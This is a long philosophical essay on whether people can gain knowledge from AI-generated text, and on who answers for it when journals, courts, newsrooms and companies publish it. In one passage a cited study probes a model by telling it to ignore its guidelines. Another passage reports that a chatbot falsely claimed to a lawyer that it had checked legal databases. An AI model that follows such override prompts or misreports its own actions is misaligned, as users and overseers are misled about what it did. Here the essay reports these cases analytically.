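A more serious obstacle is the idea that nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, states roughly that if a hearer knows something and believes it solely because a speaker told her, then the speaker knows it too. Philosophers call this a counter-closure principle because it goes from knowledge back to its source, whereas closure principles go from what someone knows to what follows from it. If a chatbot has no beliefs, then on most accounts it has no knowledge, and by this principle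 nobody could gain knowledge from its testimony.

Baggio rejects the principle. He first points out that the corresponding principle for reasoning fails. A man looks at his expensive watch, reads 2:58 when it is actually 2:57, and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. He reasoned from a falsehood, but he surely knows that he isn't late, and if someone corrected him, he could rely instead on the thought that it was about three.

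Baggio argues that a science teacher called Lilith and an imaginary medical system called HealthBot-X play the same role in testimony, since both convey information reliably without believing it. Lilith denies climate change but teaches the consensus accurately. HealthBot-X helps diagnose a man called Tom, who has had muscle weakness and episodes of paralysis for more than five years that no specialist can explain. His partner enters his symptoms and scans, and the system suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and an antibody test to confirm it. The doctors review its reasoning, come to believe the diagnosis and treat him successfully.

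The medical case is less clear than the classroom case because, once the antibody test comes back positive, the doctors' knowledge may rest on the test. Baggio replies that we would have credited the system with helping the doctors to learn if it had held beliefs, so refusing it credit because it has no beliefs begs the question. This reply shows that the system helped, but not that the doctors knew the diagnosis before they had the test result.

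A defender of counter-closure could also fall back on a weaker principle, that only the first person in the chain has to know. Stella's case would meet this condition because her textbook presumably had an author who knew that humans evolved. Baggio's best reply is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It predicted structures that nobody had worked out, so there was no first knower. Biologists can rely on such a prediction because researchers have checked many earlier ones against experiments.

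The defender's one remaining reply is that counter-closure covers only testimony. A thermometer doesn't have to know the temperature for you to learn it from one. Perhaps AlphaFold's users are likewise reading an instrument. If so, the woman in the cellar can learn from a reliable chatbot under counter-closure, but not by testimony.

### Testimony, a read-out or a third kind?

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes instrument-based belief, which relies on an instrument's "read-out", from testimony-based belief, which relies on another speaker's testimony. He takes such a speaker to be someone others can assess as rational and responsible. When a computer gives false information, he says, "we will blame the programmer" or our own use of the program, not the computer.

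In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) thinks that a chatbot fits neither the category of instruments nor that of testimony. Accounts of instruments are about signs, such as a fuel gauge that shows half full because of the amount of fuel in the tank. They focus on whether the gauge and the driver's eyes work properly, and mostly leave out sentences. Accounts of testimony cover sentences but assume a human speaker. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that people form from a non-human source's sentences.

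He then gives a narrower definition in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024). A person gains knowledge by "AI-testimony" when an AI system generates an output that states or implies a truth, an algorithm delivers it with no other human directly involved, and receiving it feels much like receiving a person's testimony. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't count, because a person composed it. The chatbot's answer in the cellar would count if it were true, but the same sentence in the signed manual probably wouldn't, because an engineer put it there.

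Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that new categories like these do little to help anyone decide when to believe a machine and can leave out important cases. Suppose a student has several models each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student selected the essay, it may not be AI-testimony under Freiman's definition. Bell proposes that philosophers treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers unless some relevant difference is obvious. A reader choosing between two systems, for example, can compare their track records and look for bias, as she would with two experts.

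Bell is right that the label settles little. His method works well for choosing between sources, but less well for finding out who stands behind an answer. One difference Bell himself lists between human testifiers and AI systems is that only the humans can be proper targets of resentment.

Freiman rejects another suggestion, that a chatbot passes on the testimony of everyone who wrote its training text. He argues that those writers did not intend to tell the user anything, and that treating the system as a collective knower makes it sound like a person. He also worries that talk of a group hides the engineers and companies who should answer for the product.

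A weaker claim about training text is easier to defend. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a model can inherit the effects of corrections that people made before its training. If engineers measured pumps, found mistakes in their manuals and fixed them, the fixes may shape what the model later writes. He calls this "derivative answerability", but the term means only that past errors affected the output. It doesn't require anyone to be available to answer for it. The corrections must also have been meant to make the text more accurate. A model trained on propaganda inherits text that its writers revised to please an audience or a party. If the manufacturer withdraws the two-minute figure after training ends, the model will keep giving it unless something, such as a search, supplies the updated information.

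### Five ways to judge a source

A reader who accepts reliabilism still has to decide which answers to believe. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus is happy to believe a shop's website that lists a product as out of stock, but he argues that chatbots undermine five methods people use to judge what they read. He was writing about chatbots like ChatGPT in 2023. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, which changes some of his conclusions.

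Magnus says that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models only how people talk and not the world they talk about. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Its output had told one of them that it had checked the legal databases, though it had no access to them. His general claim now looks too strong, since developers also train models on images and on the results of running code. Either way, when a chatbot links to the manufacturer's manual, the reader can rely on the manufacturer's authority instead of the chatbot's.

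She has to open the link, though, because the cited manual might be for a different pump. Reynolds describes how a search can appear to work and still go wrong. The index may be out of date, or the system may retrieve only half of the relevant passage or pick a page because its wording resembles the question.

Readers also judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so fluency is some evidence of knowledge. Chatbots can write fluently about anything, so their fluency isn't evidence that they know the subject. Links may make the problem worse, because a page full of them looks well researched to someone who doesn't click them.

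A third method is to ask whether the claim itself is plausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that this is wrong without knowing the thesis, because two of the names don't match. But plausibility only helps to rule answers out. It doesn't help a reader decide whether a pump's running limit is two minutes or thirty seconds, since both are plausible.

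Magnus calls his fourth method calibration. You ask a source about things you already know, and if it does well, you trust it on the rest. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. But ChatGPT could give a good account of a well-known argument about science and values and a terrible one of the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers.

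Finally, you can consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway doesn't need the chatbot. The second point has become less convincing, because finding the right page is now one of the main uses of chatbots.

### Measured accuracy

Magnus also doubts that a single accuracy rate would mean much, because the rate would depend on the chatbot, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. A large test of answers about the news partly supports his view.

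In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

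An answer could be true and still count towards the 45% because it credited the wrong broadcaster, so the figure is not an error rate. The judges worked for organisations that compete with these products for an audience, and the systems tested are now more than a year old. But the 31% matters for Magnus's argument, because it shows that a citation was often a poor guide to where an answer came from.

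The gap between Gemini's 76% and the 45% for all four products also shows how an average over several chatbots can mislead. Suppose a test of four chatbots on how to vote finds that one is wrong 30% of the time and the other three are each wrong 10% of the time, for an average of 15%. A voter who had read only the average would trust the first chatbot too much and the others too little.

### Which figure does the reader need?

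Suppose a model gives the right running limit for a pump 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time for rare pumps, which make up 5% of the questions. In 1,000 answers, it makes 50 errors. Twenty of these, or 40%, are among the 50 answers about rare pumps. The other 30 are among the 950 answers about common pumps, where it is right about 97% of the time.

If the woman in the cellar has a rare pump, the 60% figure is the one that applies to her question. The developer can truthfully advertise 95%, but that is an average across all questions. Once she learns that her pump is rare, she has a defeater for any belief she based on the higher figure. Magnus's calibration method could mislead her badly. If she first tests the model on three common pumps, there is about a 91% chance that it will get all three right. If it does, she will trust it more about her own pump, when she should trust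 it less.

This is a practical version of what epistemologists call the generality problem. We can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and its success rate depends on the description. Zimmerman raises the problem using one of Lackey's own examples. Helen, who is usually reliable, tells Fred that Lucy is an expert on birds. Lucy isn't, but Fred believes what she says about albatrosses. His method is bad if we describe it as trusting Lucy about birds, but it may be very good if we describe it as trusting people on subjects where Helen says they are experts.

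Even the 60% figure may cover too broad a group of questions. Suppose the model finds the manual for 20 of the 50 rare pumps and gets 18 of those right (90%), but gets only 12 of the other 30 right without a manual (40%). If she narrowed the group to her own question alone, the rate would be either 100% or zero, and she wouldn't know which. The most useful rate is for the narrowest group of questions that she can tell includes hers and that somebody has tested often enough, and 20 cases are hardly enough.

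She might ask a second model. Suppose it also gives the right figure for 60% of rare pumps, that the two models make their errors independently, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong figure one time in ten. They will agree on the right figure in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and on a wrong one in 1.6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1), so when they agree, they are right about 96% of the time (0.36 / 0.376). But if both took the figure from the same misprinted web page, the second answer adds no evidence. Reynolds points out more generally that a check is useful only if it doesn't repeat the error it is meant to catch.

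### When nobody's word is needed

A mathematician can sometimes accept a model's proof without relying on the model's track record. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write a proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the model found the proof by guesswork. The reader still relies on the checker, but its core is a fairly small program that experts have examined and anyone can rerun.

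Baggio imagines a rebellious genius who presents a correct proof of a famous conjecture but refuses to commit himself to any of it. Experts in the audience could still learn that the conjecture is true by following the steps. With a machine-checked proof, even someone who couldn't follow the steps could learn that it is true.

However, the checker establishes only the formal statement. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero, so "2 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. A reader who took this for ordinary arithmetic would be misled, even though the proof is correct. A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Lean would accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 6 is a perfect square, because no prime is divisible by 6. In a long piece of work, a mistake like this can go unnoticed in a definition.

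So someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language has to vouch that the formal statement means the same as the announced one. This is a much smaller job than vouching for the proof, which may run to many thousands of lines, and other people can question that person about it. A second model could compare the two statements instead, but then the reader would be relying on that model's record at such comparisons.

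### When nobody can check

Readers can't check a model's reports about its own inner states using a proof or a track record. If a chatbot produces text claiming that it is conscious, or that it isn't, there are no agreed correct answers to compare the claim with.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for counting an AI system's first-person report as evidence of the state it describes. The word "I" must refer to the system that produces it, and the state must help produce the report. If someone tells you that it is raining, the weather is normally part of the reason they said so. You can't learn today's weather from an old recording of the same sentence, because today's weather had no effect on the recording.

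She then looked for the origin of these reports in two families of small models with published training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the older collection used for the first stage of training. It occurs about 2,700 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues later used to teach one of the models to act as an assistant. The finished version of that model answered no in 23 of 25 trials when she asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 trials, with walks by the river and birdsong.

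These models are tiny by current standards, so the numbers may not hold for the chatbots people use now. An inner state could also still contribute to the wording, even if the wording can be traced to the training text. People also learn to talk about pain from others, but we have independent evidence that their reports depend on their pain, because the reports change with injuries and anaesthetics. Šekrst says we have no comparable evidence for these models.

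This is a reply to Petruzella's complaint about a double standard, because people can measure how often a chatbot is right about history but not how often it is right about itself. But his complaint does apply to anyone who dismisses a chatbot's claim to be conscious and then quotes its denial. Šekrst points out that the denial comes from training just as the claim does, and is no better as evidence.

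## When does a person who signs AI-written text stand behind it?

When the engineer pastes the model's sentence about the two minutes into a maintenance manual and signs it, the customer has a named person to ask, unlike the woman in the cellar. Sparrow and Flenady would say that a person can fill the testimony gap by vouching for the sentence. But the engineer hasn't checked it, so it isn't obvious how much her signature is worth.

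### Asserting, reporting and passing on

A person can do at least three things with a sentence that a model produced. She can assert it, for example by printing "This pump must not run dry for more than two minutes" in a manual, which presents the limit as true, whoever chose the words. She can report it by saying "ChatGPT gives two minutes", which is accurate if ChatGPT produced that figure, even if the real limit is thirty seconds. Or she can pass it on without comment, for example by pasting it into an email.

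*Mediated Testimony, or the Epistemology of Reporting the Words of Others*, by Claveau and Turbide, provides a framework for separating reporting a claim from standing behind it. Most accounts of testimony involve a speaker and a hearer. The paper adds a mediator, such as a journalist or a search engine, that reports to the hearer what the speaker conveyed, along with informational cues. Suppose a shop assistant phones the manufacturer and then tells a customer that one of the manufacturer's engineers gave a limit of two minutes. The assistant is the mediator, and the engineer's job title is a cue. If the customer doubts the figure, the assistant has to answer only for reporting it correctly, and can refer her to the engineer about whether it is right.

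If an assistant gets a figure from a chatbot, there may be no speaker to whom he can refer the person he gives it to. He is still answerable for his report, including which chatbot he used and what he asked it. These details matter more than they would if the figure had come from an engineer, because a slightly different question might have led the chatbot to produce a different figure.

When someone passes text on without comment, the context largely decides whether she stands behind it. If a colleague asks an engineer how long a pump can run dry and she pastes in a chatbot's paragraph as her whole reply, he will take it as her answer, but nobody would if she pasted the same paragraph into a discussion of chatbots' mistakes. A caption can make her position clear. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone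 sharing a model's summary of a document with a note that he has reviewed it closely and thinks it did a great job. The note is plainly his own testimony, and it makes him answerable for the summary's quality.

Academics disagree about which of these acts an author performs when she borrows a model's wording. In a discussion reported in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, one commenter said borrowing was more like quoting a text than like taking advice. The philosopher Brian Weatherson replied that people should treat chatbots more like the writing tools they already use, such as spell checkers, which nobody acknowledges using. Putting a claim in quotation marks as the model's also leaves readers unsure whether the author believes it, because she has only reported it.

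### "Not your testimony"

Benson-Tilsen argues that people shouldn't share a model's text as if someone had written it. He thinks readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words. Two people might publish identical texts, one after a month's work and the other after a minute's prompting, but they would answer a follow-up question very differently.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that someone who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable she is on that subject, and that they should be able to trace the claim to its source. In his example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, there is only one accuser, and David can find this out by asking them. A model's text can't be traced this way, so one careless writer's claim can look like a consensus.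 He also argues that there is no mind behind a model's text. One commenter thought his conclusion would hold even if models had minds, because the text still wouldn't be the sender's testimony.

Benson-Tilsen argues against posting such text whether or not it contains something surprising. If it does, and you haven't thoroughly investigated the surprising part, you don't know it well enough to post it. If you have investigated it, you could write something better and more interesting yourself. And if nothing in the text is surprising, there seems to be no reason to post it.

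He is right about surprising claims that nobody has checked, but his claim is weaker for people who have done the checking. One reader replied that making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. An engineer may know why a dry seal fails and still write a confusing paragraph about it. A Dutch reader said his directness can upset people who don't share his background, and compared using a model to rephrase his messages to having them translated. People who work in a second language usually read it better than they write it, so they can judge a draft they couldn't have written. But they may miss a shade of meaning, and rewriting can damage ideas in any language. A PhD student complained that a supervisor kept running the student's rough mathematical notes through a model and returning them garbled, which the student could tell because the ideas were the student's own.

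Whether text is unsurprising depends on who is reading. The customer may not know about the running limit, even if the engineer considers it routine.

Ghostwriting already showed that people can stand behind words they didn't compose. If a minister announces that a bridge is safe, the public will hold her to it, and she can't excuse herself by saying that a speechwriter chose the words. However, one of Benson-Tilsen's readers thought that publishing a human ghostwriter's expansion of your rough draft would be nearly as bad as publishing a model's, because you would be taking responsibility for words you might not have read closely. He said this was never much of a problem, because ghostwriters cost far more than models. A good speechwriter can also tell the minister where a figure came from, and can refuse to write something he knows is false. A minister who uses a model may have to do more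 checking herself.

The value of some texts depends on a particular person having something to tell. Another reader compared a post containing a 2,000-digit counterexample to a well-known conjecture, which anyone could verify, with a post of first-person accounts from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would keep its value but the accounts would be worthless. The reader was worried about a recent post that its author had produced with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's model, and that included lines about the author's teenage years. The author then published his original draft, which contained those lines word for word.

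Benson-Tilsen accepts that his objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. He also says that thinking about a text improves it only if you would change it on finding a fault. This suggests a test for text that a person leaves unchanged. The engineer made a judgement in leaving "two minutes" in place if she would have crossed out a wrong limit, but not if she would have left any plausible figure there.

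### Nodding along

However, a person can easily mistake agreeing with a text for judging it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, sees "a huge cognitive difference between nodding along while reading something" and producing the text yourself. When reading, you accept an approximate word even if you would have looked for a better one when writing. He also doubts that experts know everything that shapes their choice of words, so they can't check for all of it afterwards. He therefore treats the fact that an expert composed a text as evidence that it deserves attention. He thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he does not oppose every use of models in writing.

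Several philosophers objected. Dale Miller said that whether a human wrote a paper matters less once the journal *Ethics* has published it, because publication there is such strong evidence that the paper is worth reading. A commenter replied that papers vary a great deal even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic for much longer than the referees. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about word choice but disagreed that journals should require human authorship. Since nobody can verify human authorship, editors would have to rely on pledges and on their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trusted.

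Matthew Braham circulated a test of spotting AI-written text, and his colleagues got between 53% and 66% right. The texts were short hotel reviews, so an editor might do better with a long paper. Braham also described marking 49 exam scripts and comparing his marks on one question with Claude's. He found that he had missed things, lost focus, and marked neat handwriting more generously.

These are good objections to a rule for journals, but they don't refute Schwitzgebel's point about nodding along. If anything, Braham's experience supports it, since his attention wandered even though he was reading carefully. The engineer who signs the text could guard against this by looking up the limit in the test results and writing it down before she reads the model's sentence. She would then be comparing two figures instead of agreeing with one. This works less well for checking emphasis or noticing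 a warning that the model left out.

Another dispute concerns what academic writing is for. Daniel Kodsi, editor of the *Philosophers' Magazine*, regards AI as a support for writers, like dictionaries and editors, and says that what matters is "the research, not the researcher". In reply, Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) argues that scholars publish mainly to expose their work to criticism from people who can correct it. Writing their own paragraphs prepares them for this criticism because it makes them work out how their claims depend on each other. This is probably true of most scholars, but barristers prepare to defend documents that other people drafted, so writing is not the only way to prepare.

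### Four conditions

A person who signs a text in the ordinary way becomes answerable for it, even if she hasn't read it and is unable to meet that obligation. To meet it, she must be able to answer questions about the text, give reasons for its claims and withdraw a claim.

She can't answer questions about a text she doesn't understand. The programmer who blogs as seanmonstar (2026), in *I want your own words*, asks people not to send him AI-written bug reports partly because he can't tell whether they understood them well enough to be questioned. To give reasons, she must have checked the text or have good grounds for trusting its source. To withdraw a claim, she must be within reach and willing to admit a mistake. So a signer fully endorses a text when:

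1. she understands it;
2. she has checked it, or has good grounds for relying on whatever produced it;
3. she can answer questions about it;
4. she will correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

Co-authors can meet the first condition together by sharing the work of understanding a text, as long as they cover all of it between them. A statistician who co-signs a paper on kidney disease may not follow the section on biopsies, but she can refer a reader to a co-author who does. If a model wrote that section and none of the co-authors follows it, she has no one to refer the reader to.

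A signer can meet either the second or the third condition without meeting the other. An engineer who has tested a model on 300 pumps has grounds for trusting its next answer but can't explain it. A student who has memorised good replies can defend an essay whose figures he never checked. The fourth condition has to be about what the signer is prepared to do when she signs, because an author who dies the day after publication has still stood behind her book.

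As well as meeting the four conditions, a person must sign the text or publicly present it as their own claim in some other way. A colleague who reads the manual as a favour might meet all four, but the customer is not entitled to hold her responsible for what it says.

For some texts, even a signature and all four conditions would not be enough, because the wording is part of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, aiming to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Even if the mother had then read the statement, agreed with every word and been ready to answer questions, a judge would still want to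 know how she would have described the harm herself. Her approval could not show that, because the officer had set the tone before she saw a draft.

### The engineer's manual

Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) distinguishes texts that are products from texts that are a means to something else, and tentatively suggests user manuals as an example of a product. But a customer whose seal burns out after ninety seconds will want to know how anyone arrived at the manual's figure of two minutes, even though she didn't read the manual to learn how the engineer thinks.

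In the original case, the engineer understands the sentence because she knows what happens to a dry seal. But she hasn't checked it, and she has no record of the model's accuracy to rely on. She can say only that a model wrote it. She may be willing to correct it, though printed manuals are hard to recall. So she is answerable to the customer but can't give the justification she owes. She would have been just as careless if the figure had been right.

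Now suppose she had read the test report first. In the tests, the first seal failed after 200 seconds, and the company divides such results by a safety factor of 1.5. That gives 133 seconds, which she would round down to two minutes. She can explain this to the customer and add that the tests used cold water. She stands behind the sentence as firmly as if she had written it herself, and the customer has little reason to care that an AI wrote it.

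Checking everything is harder when the model has drafted the whole manual. Suppose it contains 400 statements, and 60 of them are limits or warnings that could ruin a pump or injure someone if they were wrong. She checks all 60, then checks a random 40 of the other 340 and finds no mistakes in that sample. If 17 of the 340 (5%) were wrong, a sample of 40 would miss all of them about 11% of the time, so she can't rule out a dozen or so minor errors. It still seems reasonable for her to sign, because she has checked every statement that could do serious damage and customers can report errors in the rest. It would not be reasonable if she had only checked a random sample of all 400 and left most of the warnings unread.

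### What journals require

In 2023 two bodies that advise academic journals, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, issued guidelines that exclude AI systems from authorship and tell authors to declare their use of AI. The authorship rule means that every paper has a person who must respond to criticism. Declaring AI use helps readers understand how the text was produced, but it doesn't make anyone more answerable for it.

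Few authors disclose that they used AI to write. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in *PNAS* in February 2026, He and Bu (2025) studied 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure. Judging by patterns in the wording of papers, AI use grew as quickly in journals with policies as in those without. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. By the first quarter of 2025 the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%, but their estimate of AI use was roughly 17%, about 40 times higher.

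Most of these 75,000 papers probably involved no AI writing, so the figure is not a count of papers that broke a rule. He and Bu looked for disclosures in methods sections and acknowledgements, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. Some publishers don't ask authors to disclose "light editing", a category that one critic attacks as vague in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* (Bradford). The method also can't distinguish a paper with polished English from one whose argument came from a model. Even so, a gap of forty to one is too large for these points to explain easily, and some authors are hiding their use of AI. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026), the owner of an author-services company reports that more and more clients ask the company to remove signs of AI from their texts.

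An author who used a model to fix her grammar and checked every claim stands behind her paper even if she tells nobody, but one who discloses the model and checks nothing is in the same position as the engineer. The more worrying failures are papers that nobody seems to have checked. *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson 2026) discusses an article on drug-enhanced sport that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in August 2025. Seven months later, Ognjen Arandjelović argued in the rival journal *Bioethics* that the article contained fabricated references and showed clear signs of AI involvement. Neither the reviewers nor the editors had noticed. The editor of *Bioethics* wrote that his publisher's automatic reference check would have stopped the article before review. Such a check is worth having, but Arandjelović also complained of references that did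 not support the claims attached to them, which someone can find only by reading the sources.

### What courts require

The clearest rule is in the courts, where a lawyer who files a brief must verify what it cites. On 4 December 2026 the Supreme Court of Nebraska ruled on a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough and couldn't explain where the cases came from, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not need to find out whether anyone had, because the duty to verify is the same with or without AI. It struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline.

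The same duty applies when people do the ghostwriting. In June 2026, in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months for briefs that contained nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026) mentions their "extraordinary confession" that they had not vetted citations used by unlicensed brief writers. They had also blamed typographical errors and repeatedly denied that AI was involved, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

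*Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs* (adversecounsel, 2026), a post on a legal technology forum, reports that for the next two years lawyers at their firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether they used generative AI and which tool, and that the lawyer who signs must certify that she personally reviewed the filing and verified its citations. The fine is a liability, and the certificate covers most of the second condition for endorsement. But a lawyer could truthfully sign the certificate without being able to defend the argument that the citations support.

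Lawyers who have not read their sources struggle to answer a judge's questions about them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When questioned, they filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

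Damien Charlotin's database grew from 1,455 decisions in May 2026 to 2,184 by 10 October. In most of them, a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, though the database also includes a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the October version and found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of more than $1, which may be a penalty or an award of legal fees. The median sum was $3,000. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

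The error rates measured in specialist legal research tools are too high for a lawyer to rely on the tools instead of checking each citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If a tool hallucinates in 17% of its answers, and its errors are independent, a brief that draws on ten answers has about an 84% chance of including at least one hallucination (1 − 0.83^10). Newer tools may do better, but they would need to be far more accurate before a lawyer could reasonably skip the checks.

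Courts give credit to lawyers who take responsibility for a mistake. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. He had not met the second condition when he signed, and the court held that against him, but he met the fourth.

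Responsibility can also extend beyond the person who signs. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who filed invented citations. The lawyer was responsible for how his firm produced its filings, even though he had not submitted these himself.

### Newsrooms and the European exception

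Journalists often act as mediators, and a mediator can fail by attributing words to someone who never said them. In New Mexico, a court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica made a similar mistake when its article about an AI agent's dispute with a programmer, Scott Shambaugh, attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written.

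404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports what happened next. One of the two reporters, Benj Edwards, said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of the blog's own words. He said he and his co-author had written the article themselves. The site took the article down the day it appeared. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. Answerability worked here, although no court had ordered anybody to pay. People had someone to complain to, the site withdrew the quotations, and Edwards accepted the blame.

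It also shows how much co-authors take on trust. Kyle Orland, whose name was also on the article, said he had always followed the site's AI rule to the best of his knowledge. That rule allows AI-generated material only if the site labels it and presents it as a demonstration, so its journalists may report what a model produced but may not use a model's text to make their own assertions. Readers can easily understand this rule, but it would forbid the engineer's sentence even after she had checked it against the test report.

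Online forums have tried both requiring users to answer for AI-written text and requiring them to disclose it. An earlier LessWrong policy required people who wrote with AI to "vouch for everything in the result". The EA Forum chose to enforce disclosure, make low-quality posts less visible, and let readers decide what to read.

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act treats endorsement as a substitute for disclosure. Organisations that use AI to generate or alter text, and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

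This seems a sensible trade, because a reader who can hold a newspaper responsible for its words has less need to know which program drafted them. But the exception requires less than the four conditions do. The responsible party may be a company, and the article does not require the reviewer to understand the text, check its claims or be available to readers. An editor's quick read before a deadline might well qualify. The provision therefore ensures that a regulator can find somebody to hold liable, but leaves it to the publisher whether anyone could explain a particular sentence. It probably doesn't cover the pump manual, since a running limit is hardly a matter of public interest.

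### Who signs a proof that a model found?

When an AI system finds a mathematical result, it isn't obvious whose name belongs on it. The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics (2026) recommends first that mathematicians disclose their use of AI. Disclosure tells readers whether a model was involved, but not who will take responsibility for the result.

Being credited with a result is different from being answerable for it, and some results need very little answerability. A commenter at Daily Nous mentions that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain systems of polynomials can be reversed. The model found an explicit counterexample in three variables. Other mathematicians could check it by algebra, so they didn't have to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for it.

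A long proof is harder to vouch for. The Leiden Declaration warns that automated methods can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. Even when a computer has checked the proof, someone has to take responsibility for the translation between code and ordinary mathematics. If Sparrow and Flenady are right about machines and responsibility, a model named as the author couldn't do that. A company can correct a paper and has a reputation to lose, but readers can't tell from its name who there, if anyone, understood the argument.

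The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, and about ten were worth reading. If the company published them all, it could be made to retract the bad ones, but for most of the papers it would have no mathematician ready to answer questions, because nobody can understand 1,000 papers in a few weeks. A mathematician who had worked through one of the ten could sign it on the same terms as the engineer who opened the test report.

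## Who answers when a company's chatbot speaks?

When a customer asks the support bot on the pump manufacturer's website for the running limit, nobody at the company reads the answer before she does. But it appears under the company's name and logo, so she has some reason to think the company is telling her something. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, in which one party (the principal) asserts something through another (the proxy), as a president does through a press secretary.

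### Sending someone else to speak

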